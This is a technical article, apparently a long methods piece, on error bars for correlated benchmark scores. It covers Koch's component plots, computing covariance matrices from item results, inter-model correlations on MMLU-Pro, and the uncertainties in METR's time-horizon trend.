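Koch gives rules of thumb for judging a line. At each point where the line lies outside the inner bar, the reader checks which style of hatching is on that side. If the style is the same at all these points, the line departs from the data in the direction of the first component and should be compared with the outer ends of the bars. If the styles differ, it should be compared with the inner ends. The distinction does not matter where the hatched stretch is too short for a reader to recognise its style.

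These rules distinguish the two lines from the six-point example, whose misfit scores were 1.5 and 15. The line one standard error above every point meets the same hatching everywhere, so the outer ends apply, and the line just touches them. The line that alternates above and below the points meets both styles of hatching, so the inner ends apply. It passes outside all six inner bars, at a distance of 1.6 inner bars from each point. Since the remaining errors are independent, a correct line would miss all six inner bars only about once in a thousand times.

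The hatched part of each bar shows an error that moves all six scores together, so a line that passes through all six outer bars, or misses all six, has been tested only once. Suppose a line runs 3 points above all six checkpoints and misses every outer bar. The average of the six scores has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the gap is a single deviation of 1.8 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.07. With independent errors, the same gap would have a p-value of about 0.0002, so a reader who treated the six misses as separate evidence would be far too confident that the line doesn't fit.

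The rules can also accept a line that fits badly when the correlation is very strong. If the correlation were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the inner bars would be only 0.32 times as long as the full bars. A line could then pass exactly through the first, third and fifth points and touch the upper ends of the full bars at the other three. Because it goes outside the inner bars only on the upper side, where the hatching matches, the rules use the outer ends as the limit, and the line passes. Yet its squared Mahalanobis distance is 15.3 on six degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.02.

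When the points are equally correlated, readers can avoid this mistake by judging the fit in two steps. They first imagine sliding the line up or down until it runs through the middle of the points, and count that slide as a single deviation. They then compare the shifted line with the inner bars. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, sliding the line down by half a standard error leaves it half a standard error from every point, outside all six inner bars. The two steps correspond to the two parts of the distance formula for equal correlations in the previous section.

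Even this reading can miss a trend. In the earlier example, scores rose by 4 points over six checkpoints, and the slope had a p-value of 0.008. A flat line through the average score is 2 points from the first and last checkpoints and at most 1.2 points from the others, so it hits four of the six inner bars. This is the two thirds that a reader would expect of a correct line. The bars are now the right length, but counting hits ignores whether the scores drift steadily from one side of the line to the other, which is the sign of a slope. A direct test of the slope is still necessary.

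### A measurement from neutrino physics

Koch's real example comes from T2K, a neutrino experiment in Japan. In *Characterisation of nuclear effects in muon-neutrino scattering on hydrocarbon*, Abe, Amey and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when a neutrino hits an atomic nucleus. They selected collisions that produced a muon and at least one proton. If the rest of the nucleus had no effect, the sideways momenta of the two particles would cancel exactly. The researchers measured how far the momenta were from cancelling, divided the results into eight ranges, or bins, and estimated the collision rate in each.

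The detector sometimes records a collision in the wrong bin, so the analysis has to correct for this. The correction can turn small chance fluctuations in the recorded counts into large errors in the estimated rates. When the estimate is too high in one bin, it tends to be too low in the next, so neighbouring errors are negatively correlated and the points can zigzag. Abe and colleagues explain that such results are statistically sound but hard to judge by eye, so they also published a version with a penalty on jumps between bins, a technique called regularisation. The penalty makes the curve smoother but biases it towards the shape that the simulation predicted.

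In an ordinary plot of the uncorrected zigzag, the dip at the third point stands out most. The hatching in Koch's plot shows strong negative correlations between the second, third and fourth points, which suggests that the dip is a statistical fluctuation. At all three points, the smoothed curve lies on the side with matching hatching, so its deviation follows the first component. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is only 1.6 on eight degrees of freedom. The standard simulation does not follow that pattern, so readers should compare it with the inner bars. Its squared distance is 27.9, which gives a p-value of 0.0005.

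The hatching shows why the dip is weak evidence, but not what makes the simulation fit so badly. The last point's error bar is too short to see at the scale of the plot, so Koch draws a second version in which every value is divided by the simulation's prediction. Arrows in this version show how to change the prediction at each point to reduce the distance fastest. The first point and the last two contribute more to the disagreement than the dip does. Following the arrows to the best available position lowers the distance to 5.1, with a p-value of 0.75. One arrow points away from the measured value, because the data are correlated and moving the prediction that way improves the overall fit.

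However, the 2022 paper in which Koch introduced the arrows shows that they depend on the scale of the chart, so they don't give a unique diagnosis. In the original units, nearly all of the suggested change falls on the last bin, where the predicted rate and its error are both small. Dividing by the prediction spreads the change over more bins, although the distance between data and simulation stays the same.

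### Several components, and untested readers

The plot works best when the first eigenvalue is much larger than the rest. If two strong components affect different groups of points, the plot can show both with separate hatching styles. Koch's appendix has a readable example with ten points in two such groups. In another example, three strong components overlap on the same points, and Koch finds it very difficult to extract anything useful from the full plot. For such data, Koch advises hatching only the first component and using the correlation lines and triangles to hint at the others.

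That compromise leaves out information because it shows only the first of N components, draws correlation lines only between neighbouring points, and uses triangles that reduce each point's relation to all the others to a single number. Very different correlations can therefore produce the same triangles. In the six-point example with fading correlations, the conditional uncertainty of the four interior points is 0.69 times the full error bar, the same as in the example where every correlation is 0.6. Koch accepts that only a plot of the correlation matrix shows everything.

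Koch reports no experiment on whether readers judge fits more accurately with the new plots than with ordinary bars, and argues for the new plots using mathematics and worked examples. Koch's work also offers little direct evidence for the premise that people read correlated points as if they were independent. Koch asserts this in the 2022 paper and adds in a footnote that it is true at least of the author.

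## How can the method be applied to a benchmark curve?

Drawing Koch's plot requires the position of each point, its score and the covariance matrix V. Published results usually include the positions and scores, but the matrix has to be calculated from each model's result on each item.

### From item results to a covariance matrix

The analyst starts with a table with one row per item and one column per point on the curve. Each cell contains 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the average if the model answered the item several times. Every column has to cover the same items, so the analyst drops any item missing for any point. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that converts the logs of two common evaluation programs, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM, into a similar format. The library tests differences between models but does not return a covariance matrix,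 so the analyst has to compute it separately.

The next step is to subtract each column's mean, which leaves a residual in every cell. If **r**ᵢ is the list of residuals for item i, with one number for each point, and n is the number of items, then

$$V=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf r_i\mathbf r_i^{\mathsf T}$$

Each term in the sum is a square table of the products of the item's residuals at each pair of points. Dividing the sum by n − 1 gives the covariance of the results on a single item. Dividing the result by n gives the covariance of the averages, which are the scores on the curve. In Python, the calculation is `numpy.cov(table, rowvar=False) / n`.

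Four items and three checkpoints are enough to follow the arithmetic, though far too few for a real estimate.

| Item | Results at checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 |
| B | 0, 1, 1 | −0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | −0.25, −0.50, 0.25 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | −0.25, −0.50, −0.75 |

For checkpoints 1 and 2, the products of the residuals are 0.375, −0.125, 0.125 and 0.125. They add up to 0.5, and dividing by 4 × 3 gives a covariance of 0.042. The same calculation gives variances of 0.063 and 0.083, so the correlation is 0.58.

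The matrix also contains the standard error of any weighted sum of the scores, such as a difference, an average or a least-squares slope. If **a** is the list of weights, the standard error is √(**a**ᵀV**a**). Weights of 1 and −1 on two points A and B give the earlier formula for the standard error of a difference. Miller also computes it directly from dᵢ, the difference between the two results on each item:

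$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}=\sqrt{V_{AA}+V_{BB}-2V_{AB}}$$

In the small table, checkpoint 2 differs from checkpoint 1 only on item B, and both versions of the formula give a standard error of 0.25. Comparing the two versions for a few pairs of checkpoints is a quick way to check a computed matrix.

### Items that come in groups

The formula for V assumes that the benchmark's makers drew the items independently. Many tests break this assumption because their items come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. The remedy is to add up the residuals within each cluster before multiplying them:

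$$V_{\text{cluster}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \mathbf R_c\mathbf R_c^{\mathsf T},\qquad \mathbf R_c=\sum_{i\in c}\mathbf r_i$$

The diagonal of this matrix is the square of Miller's clustered standard error. Applying the weights 1 and −1 gives Miller's formula for a difference that is both paired and clustered:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

The correction can be large. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one. That ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between a model's results on two translations of the same question.

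Ignoring clusters can make the error bars too short and also hide much of the shared component. Suppose the same MGSM questions are hard for two checkpoints, and their results have nothing else in common. The ordinary formula, which ignores clusters, would give a correlation of 0.28 between their scores. The cluster formula would give about 0.80, because it adds up the scores on each question's ten translations, which averages out much of the variation specific to one translation and one checkpoint.

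Repeated answers to one question are a cluster too. If an analyst enters ten answers to one question as separate rows and uses the ordinary formula, they are treated as answers to ten different questions. Averaging the answers to each question before filling in the table avoids this mistake.

### The joint bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the same matrix by simulation. The analyst draws n rows of the table at random, with replacement, and averages each column to get one simulated curve, so every point on the curve uses the same drawn items. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the covariance matrix of the simulated curves is close to V. With unlimited repetitions, it would be V multiplied by (n − 1)/n. For clustered items, the analyst draws whole clusters, as Chandrahas's library does when computing an interval for one model.

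For plain averages, the simulation adds nothing to the formula, and Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. It is useful when the plotted quantity is something other than an average, such as a median or a value read off a fitted curve. The analyst then recomputes that quantity for every point in every simulated test.

The bootstrap misses the correlation between errors if the analyst runs it separately for each checkpoint. One simulated test may then contain item A twice for checkpoint 1 and not at all for checkpoint 2. Because the draws are independent, the simulated errors are too, whatever the true correlation. The bars still have the right length, so the mistake isn't visible on an ordinary chart. A component plot made from these simulations would show almost no hatching, which a reader would take as evidence that the errors are unrelated.

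### Correlations between six models on MMLU-Pro

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) provides data for judging how strong the correlations are in practice. It uses the stored answers of six openly available models, each with six or seven billion parameters, to the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. The models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%, with standard errors between 1.10 and 1.17 percentage points.

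The paper does not print correlations, but they follow from its standard errors. The standard error of the difference between the best and the worst model was 1.28 points. With independent errors it would have been about 1.6. If each single score has a standard error of about 1.14 points, then

$$\rho\approx 1-\frac{\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}^2}{2\,\mathrm{SE}^2}=1-\frac{0.0128^2}{2\times 0.0114^2}\approx 0.37$$

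The same calculation for all 15 pairs, using each model's own standard error, gives correlations from 0.26 to 0.50, with an average of 0.35. The highest correlation is between Yi-6B and Yi-6B-Chat, two versions of the same model.

The paper's statistical model offers a check on that average. It treats each result as the sum of an effect of the model, an effect of the subject, an effect of the question and a remainder. The estimated variances are 0.0106 for subjects, 0.0572 for questions and 0.1265 for the remainder. All six models share the subject and question effects, so the correlation between any two of them should be

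$$\frac{0.0106+0.0572}{0.0106+0.0572+0.1265}\approx 0.35$$

Individual questions account for about five sixths of the shared variance, and subjects account for the other sixth. When Mandujano Reyes first fitted a version with subject effects alone, the standard error of a difference was 1.57 points, almost as large as for independent errors. Adding question effects lowered it to 1.30. Each model's subject scores therefore can't replace its results on individual questions.

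The 15 correlations form a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is about 2.75, or 46% of the total of 6. The other five eigenvalues average 0.65, and none is above 0.9. A component plot of these six scores would have the same hatching above every point and inner bars about 0.8 times as long as the full ones. Because 46% is below NuStatTools' default threshold of half the total variance, it would add another component. The extra hatching would be barely visible.

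Six small models on one test could be unusual. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) examined the covariances between models on 50 benchmarks, including tests of programming, mathematics and computer use. On average, 99.4% of the covariances on a benchmark were positive. They also reported that the covariances were close to equal, with an average similarity of 92.4% on a scale where 100% means complete equality. But even at 92.4%, the covariances can have a standard deviation of about 40% of their mean. Equal correlation is a reasonable first guess for a set of finished models, but an analyst with item results doesn't need to assume it.

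### A curve on which solved items stay solved

The MMLU-Pro scores lie within six points of each other, but a training curve can cover most of the scale, and then the correlations cannot all be equal. Suppose five checkpoints score 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%, and each checkpoint solves every item that earlier checkpoints solved. This example is artificial, but its correlations follow exactly from the scores.

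Take two checkpoints with scores p and q, where p is the lower. The earlier checkpoint's solved items are all among the later one's, so the share of items that both solve is p. The covariance of their results on one item is that share minus the product of the scores, p − pq, or p(1 − q). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

$$\rho=\frac{p(1-q)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}}$$

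If each checkpoint answers every item once, this is the highest correlation that two checkpoints with these scores can have, because the share of items both solve cannot exceed the lower score. The formula therefore gives the correlation in this example and the upper limit for any curve with the same scores.

| Score | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
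| 35% | 0.68 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 65% | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1 |

The correlation is about 0.7 between neighbouring checkpoints but only 0.25 between the first and last, which share few informative items. The first checkpoint's score depends on how many very easy items the test contains, and the last checkpoint's on how many very hard ones.

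The limit also shows how little readers can learn from published averages alone. Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' scores on MMLU, an older test with 14,042 questions, for which only the averages were public. The two best models scored 89.1% and 89.9%, which is compatible with any correlation from −0.12 to 0.96, so the standard error of the 0.8-point gap could be from 0.08 to 0.39 points. Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions, and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Some of those gaps might have been significant if item results had been available. Miller recommends that developers publish the correlation for each pair of models they compare, so that readers can rebuild V from the correlations and standard errors without the item results.

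Real models can get questions wrong that they answered correctly earlier in training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, saved eight checkpoints of several models during fine-tuning and tested each one without randomness in its answers. Depending on the model and the test, the models answered between 6.4% and 56.1% of all questions correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the last.

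The top of that range probably reflects guessing more than forgetting. It comes from GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, on which the final model scored 25.3%, about the same as random guessing. A model that guessed independently at each of eight checkpoints would get 90% of the questions right at least once. On the mathematics test MATH-500, where guessing rarely works, the figure was between 6.4% and 29.8%. That is still enough to keep the correlations on a real training curve below the limit.

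### What the components mean

The correlation matrix of the five checkpoints has eigenvalues of 3.17, 0.95, 0.44, 0.26 and 0.18, which add up to 5.

| Component | Share of the total | Entries for the five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Joint shift | 63% | 0.39, 0.47, 0.50, 0.47, 0.39 |
| Tilt | 19% | 0.60, 0.38, 0, −0.38, −0.60 |
| Three others together | 18% | More changes of sign |

In the joint shift, all five scores move in the same direction, and the middle ones move most. In the tilt, the early scores rise while the late ones fall, or the reverse.

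Changing the mix of items can easily produce both patterns. On a typical test of 500 items, the first checkpoint solves 100, each later checkpoint solves 75 more, and 100 remain unsolved at the end. If a draw contains ten more of the easiest items and ten fewer of the unsolved ones, the test is easier overall and every score rises by 2 percentage points. If the draw instead contains ten more of the easiest items, ten more of the unsolved ones and five fewer from each of the four groups of 75, the average difficulty stays the same. The scores then change by +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2 points, which makes the curve flatter.

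Ling and colleagues give the name "common shift" to the average error across all models when an evaluator uses only a subset of a benchmark. They show that it equals the difference in average difficulty between the subset and the full test. They also show that adding models doesn't make it vanish. For N scores with equal standard errors σ and equal correlations ρ, the standard error of their average is

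$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

For the six MMLU-Pro models, this uncertainty is about 0.77 points, and adding more models with the same correlations could not bring it below 0.67. Likewise, adding points to a benchmark curve reduces the uncertainty of its height only to a limited extent.

Correlated errors could also have other causes, such as models learning the same mistakes from similar training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) compares several statistical models of how often language models fail together. Statistical models that assume all items are equally hard leave a large positive correlation unexplained, and much of it disappears when items are allowed to differ in difficulty. This supports the view that the joint shift comes from difficulty. For error bars, though, difficulty should stay in the data when V is computed, because V is meant to describe the error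 that comes from the draw of easy and hard items.

The tilt matters most to readers who care about a trend. On the 500-item test, the least-squares slope through the five scores has a standard error of 0.57 points per step, close to the 0.59 it would have if the errors were independent. The correlations barely reduce it because an eigenvalue of 0.95 means that the errors tilt the curve about as much as independent errors would. The earlier formula for equal correlations, applied with this curve's average correlation of 0.54, would give a standard error of 0.40 and make the slope look much more certain than it is. The correlations have a larger effect on the curve's average height, raising its standard error from 0.9 points for independent errors to 1.6.

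### How answer noise weakens the correlations

The calculations for the five checkpoints assume that a model's result on each item is fixed. Answer noise lowers the correlations because, as Wang showed, it adds to the variances but not to the covariances.

Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty shows by how much. The item variance there is 1/12 and the answer variance 1/6. Consider two checkpoints with exactly the same chance of success on every item. If each answers every item K times and the analyst averages the results, the correlation between their scores is

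$$\rho=\frac{1/12}{1/12+1/(6K)}=\frac{K}{K+2}$$

The checkpoints are equally good at every item, but the correlation between their scores is 0.33 with one answer per item. It rises to 0.67 with four answers and 0.83 with ten. A low correlation between single-answer scores is therefore not evidence that different items are hard for two models.

Wang's data suggest that a correlation of about 0.5 is typical. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 if the two scores have equal variances. The MMLU-Pro models have a somewhat lower correlation, perhaps because guessing on a multiple-choice test adds variation that the models do not share.

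If answer noise made up half of each point's variance on the five-checkpoint curve, all the correlations would be half as large. The patterns of the components would stay the same, but the joint shift would account for 42% of the total instead of 63%, while the tilt would still account for about 20%. Averaging over many answers reduces the noise and makes the correlations larger. Two charts of the same models can have very different hatching just because one evaluator collected more answers, so the caption should give the number of answers per item.

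### Component plot or correlation lines

Koch's rule of thumb is to use the component plot when a single component dominates, and correlation lines when the correlations are mostly between near neighbours and the points are not too crowded. For benchmark curves, the range of the scores is a good first guide to which case applies.

If five checkpoints rose only from 45% to 55% in equal steps, and solved items stayed solved, the joint shift would account for 92% of the total variance and the tilt for 5%. If answer noise made up half of each checkpoint's variance, the shares would still be 56% and 12%. One component is enough for such a curve, and for a group of finished models with similar scores and roughly equal correlations, such as the six on MMLU-Pro.

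The component plot of the curve from 20% to 80% leaves out the tilt. With Koch's median target, the inner bars are 0.77 times as long as the full bars at the two ends and 0.57 times as long in the middle. A line that is too steep runs below the early points and above the late ones, so it meets different styles of hatching at the two ends, and Koch's rules then call for the inner bars. But a reader who treats those bars as independent errors would underestimate the tilt's uncertainty by about a quarter. By default, NuStatTools would not hatch the tilt, because the joint shift alone accounts for more than half the variance, which is the tool's threshold. It would add correlation lines for the remaining errors, but those connect only neighbouring points and cannot show the two ends of the curve moving in opposite directions.

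Correlation lines suit this curve better. They would meet the error bars about 70% of the way from each point to the end of the bar. If solved items stay solved, a reader could also find the correlation between two distant checkpoints by multiplying the correlations between the neighbours along the way. For example, the correlation between the scores of 20% and 50% is 0.68 × 0.73 = 0.50. The NuStatTools function `corlines` draws the lines from the same three inputs as the component plot.

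This product rule fails when answers are noisy. If answer noise made up half of each variance, the neighbouring correlations would be 0.34 and 0.37. Their product would be 0.13, but the true correlation between the two outer points would be 0.25. The lines therefore make distant points look less related than they are when the curve is steep and each item has one answer. An analyst who cares about the slope should print its standard error, computed from V, next to either kind of plot.

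As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a component plot or correlation lines for an AI benchmark. The closest published display is probably Wang's chart of the two SWE-bench Verified training runs, which keeps the correlations but does not separate the shared part of the error from the rest.

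## What do shared tasks do to METR's time-horizon chart?

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help, publishes one of the most closely watched benchmark curves. The chart plots each model's 50% time horizon against its release date. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, that the model has an even chance of completing. The models attempt largely the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. The chart's wide, overlapping error bars have caused a dispute about what readers can conclude from it.

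### From task results to a trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the chart with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. For most tasks, the researchers timed professionals and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. A logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

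$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p is the model's chance of success, h is its 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so p is one half. In the 2025 data, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as their 50% horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on about 80% of attempts at 24-minute tasks and about 20% of attempts at 10-hour tasks.

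Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which means that the fitted horizon doubles at regular intervals. They found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

The intervals come from a three-level bootstrap, because the tasks belong to families of similar tasks. Kwa and colleagues drew families at random with replacement, then tasks within each drawn family, then attempts at each task, and repeated this 10,000 times. This method works like the clustered joint bootstrap in the previous section, as long as every model gets the same draw.

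METR's descriptions differ on whether all models share each simulated set of tasks. In a March 2026 note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Alexander Barry writes that the fit and the bootstrap run independently for each model. But Kwa and colleagues explain that a draw of easy tasks raises the horizons of all models, and they conclude that the slope of the trend is more certain than any single horizon. The trend's interval reflects this only if each simulated set of tasks is used for every model before the line is refitted. The interval for a single model is the same either way.

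### Why the trend has a narrower interval

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision of the task suite, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729, so the upper end is more than four times the lower. In the original data, which by then included models up to November 2025, the doubling time was 196 days, with an interval from 162 to 223, so the upper end is only 1.4 times the lower.

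The long span of the chart explains much of this contrast. In the 2025 paper, the horizon rises from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (2025), a factor of 3,300, or almost 12 doublings. If the horizon at one end is wrong by a factor of two, the error is one doubling out of 12, and the models in between further reduce its effect on the line.

Shared tasks can make the doubling time more or less certain, depending on the pattern of the correlations. A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. The revised suite has 11 frontier models (those with the longest horizon at release), which came out over about 32 months from March 2023. Suppose they are evenly spaced, their horizons double every 131 days (METR's estimate for this period), and each horizon has a 95% interval of a factor of two in either direction.

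| Correlation between the models' errors | 95% interval for the doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 116 to 150 days |
| 0.8 between every pair | 124 to 139 days |
| 0.8 between neighbours, fading with distance | 110 to 162 days |
| METR's published interval | 107 to 161 days |

Equal correlations narrow the interval because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts them all equally on the logarithmic scale, which leaves the trend's slope unchanged. The published interval is wider than the interval for independent errors and close to the one for fading correlations. That close match is partly luck, because real models are not evenly spaced and their intervals are lopsided. But independent draws for each model would probably have produced a narrower interval than METR published, which suggests that METR uses the same draws across models when it computes the trend's interval.

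The method should produce these fading correlations, because models far apart on the chart share few informative tasks, like the first and last checkpoints in the previous section's example. The tasks that GPT-4 solves only some of the time take people a few minutes, while those for Opus 4.5 take several hours. Kwa and colleagues are therefore right that the slope is known more precisely than any single horizon, but the chart's long span explains this better than the shared tasks do.

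### Can overlapping intervals separate two models?

In April 2026, two and a half months after the revision, critics argued that the chart's intervals were too wide to separate models that obviously differ. They noted that the intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, although every user could tell that the later model was better. A METR researcher agreed that the intervals were large but replied that they came largely from uncertainty about the task suite, so differences between models were generally significant. The researcher thought the remedy was probably a better way to present the uncertainty.

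The reply is correct that overlapping intervals don't settle whether two models differ, as the earlier comparison of two checkpoints showed. On METR's revised suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes (32 to 106) and o3 has one of 121 minutes (74 to 201). If their errors were independent on the logarithmic scale, the gap would be 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance, but a correlation of only 0.2 between the errors would put it past that threshold.

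GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are much harder to tell apart. Their horizons are 214 minutes (117 to 480) and 320 minutes (170 to 729), and the gap would be significant only if the errors had a correlation of at least 0.84. Readers can't tell from the separate intervals whether the correlation is that high. METR could answer the question by refitting both models on the same draws and publishing an interval for the ratio of their horizons.

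*Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, Kwa's January 2026 note for METR, is also more cautious than the April reply. It calls the error bars for comparisons between models only "a bit smaller" and adds that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

There is stronger evidence that most of the measured uncertainty comes from the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR page that hosts the chart, reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each mixed task, differences between tasks would contribute a variance of 0.167, and the randomness of single attempts would add 0.083. Averaging six attempts per task would reduce the variance from randomness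 to 0.014, so differences between tasks would account for 92% of the remaining variance.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models and 228 tasks. A model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas a logistic curve with independent attempts would predict about 60%. Running the models more often would therefore do little to narrow the intervals, but adding tasks would help.

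METR also reran five models on the original tasks with new evaluation software. Their horizons changed by between −35% and +34%, three of them by less than 20%. Even including any effect of the new software, these shifts are smaller than the factor of two by which the intervals typically extend in each direction.

### A natural experiment with 58 more tasks

In its January 2026 revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 others, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR printed the old and new horizons of seven models side by side, so readers can see how changing the tasks affected the whole curve.

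| Model | Horizon with 170 tasks (minutes) | Horizon with 228 tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

A shared component that moved all the horizons by the same factor would appear as an equal percentage change in every row. Instead, the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by about half, while those of the five models from 2025 rose by about a fifth. The average change across the seven models, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was only −4%, so the revision mostly tilted the curve and hardly moved its overall level. A plot that used hatching to show only a joint shift of all the models would not have warned readers that the curve could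 tilt this way.

The tilt shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161), making growth about a quarter faster. Over the full period from 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. METR had not run the three oldest models on the new tasks, so it reused their old horizons. The longer span also makes the slope less sensitive to changes at the recent end.

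METR notes that the new doubling time of 131 days lies inside the old interval, but warns that this is a weak check. The interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 170 original tasks remained in the suite, some in altered form. If the 73 additions had been random draws from the same population, and every task carried equal weight, the growth rate would typically have changed by about 0.57 of its old standard error, because

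$$\sqrt{\frac{73}{228}}\approx 0.57$$

The actual change was about 2.1 standard errors. A likely reason, according to METR, is that the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A bootstrap can't account for such a change because it only resamples tasks already in the suite. The revision is not a clean experiment, though, because METR also changed the evaluation software and estimated fewer models, and the new long tasks affect recent models' estimates more than the calculation assumes.

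### Errors in the human task times

The intervals also treat the human time for each task as exact. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When METR had no usable attempt, a researcher estimated the length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. In the revised suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

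If the people METR hired had all taken twice as long on the tasks as they should have, every horizon would be double its correct length, but the doubling time would not change. The task revision, by contrast, did not change every horizon by the same factor.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much such errors matter by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and the trend. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Barry's figures for the noise in a single attempt give a similar factor, 2.2, for an error of one standard deviation. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis ErnestScribbler tried.

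Random errors in the human times had a smaller effect, widening the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If someone gives up after three hours, the task would have taken them longer than that, so leaving such attempts out makes tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa explains that METR excluded them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

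Errors that grow with task length could still change the shape of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would look too short, and the newest models' horizons would too. Kwa argues that because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, even such an error would not change the long-run doubling time much. But Kwa also reports a colleague's warning that a systematic error in the long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

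Barry found signs of such an effect. When task lengths are estimated with noise, the longest estimates are more likely to be too high, just as the top scorer in an exam probably had some luck. Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to lengths without noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, this lowered the horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 barely changed. Barry stresses that the method is very uncertain and that the true correction for the most capable models could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

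### When the fitted curve has the wrong shape

The logistic curve can also create errors that several models share. It predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even those, which makes the whole fitted curve shallower. Barry demonstrated the effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only turned failures into successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

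Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They instead fitted a flexible curve, shared by all 26 models, that converts human time into difficulty. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both tenfold increases look equally large on METR's chart.

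This matters most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals. Redrawing the tasks does not expose this type of error, because every simulated data set is fitted with the same logistic curve. The error is shared, but it affects a stretch in the middle of the chart and would not look like a shift or a tilt. In tests on held-out task families, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted success better on all 12 of the paper's measures, but for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

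Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their statistical model gives each AI an ability score that does not depend on human time, and after rescaling, these scores nearly match METR's horizons. So the chart may be a good record of relative ability even where its conversion into minutes is doubtful.

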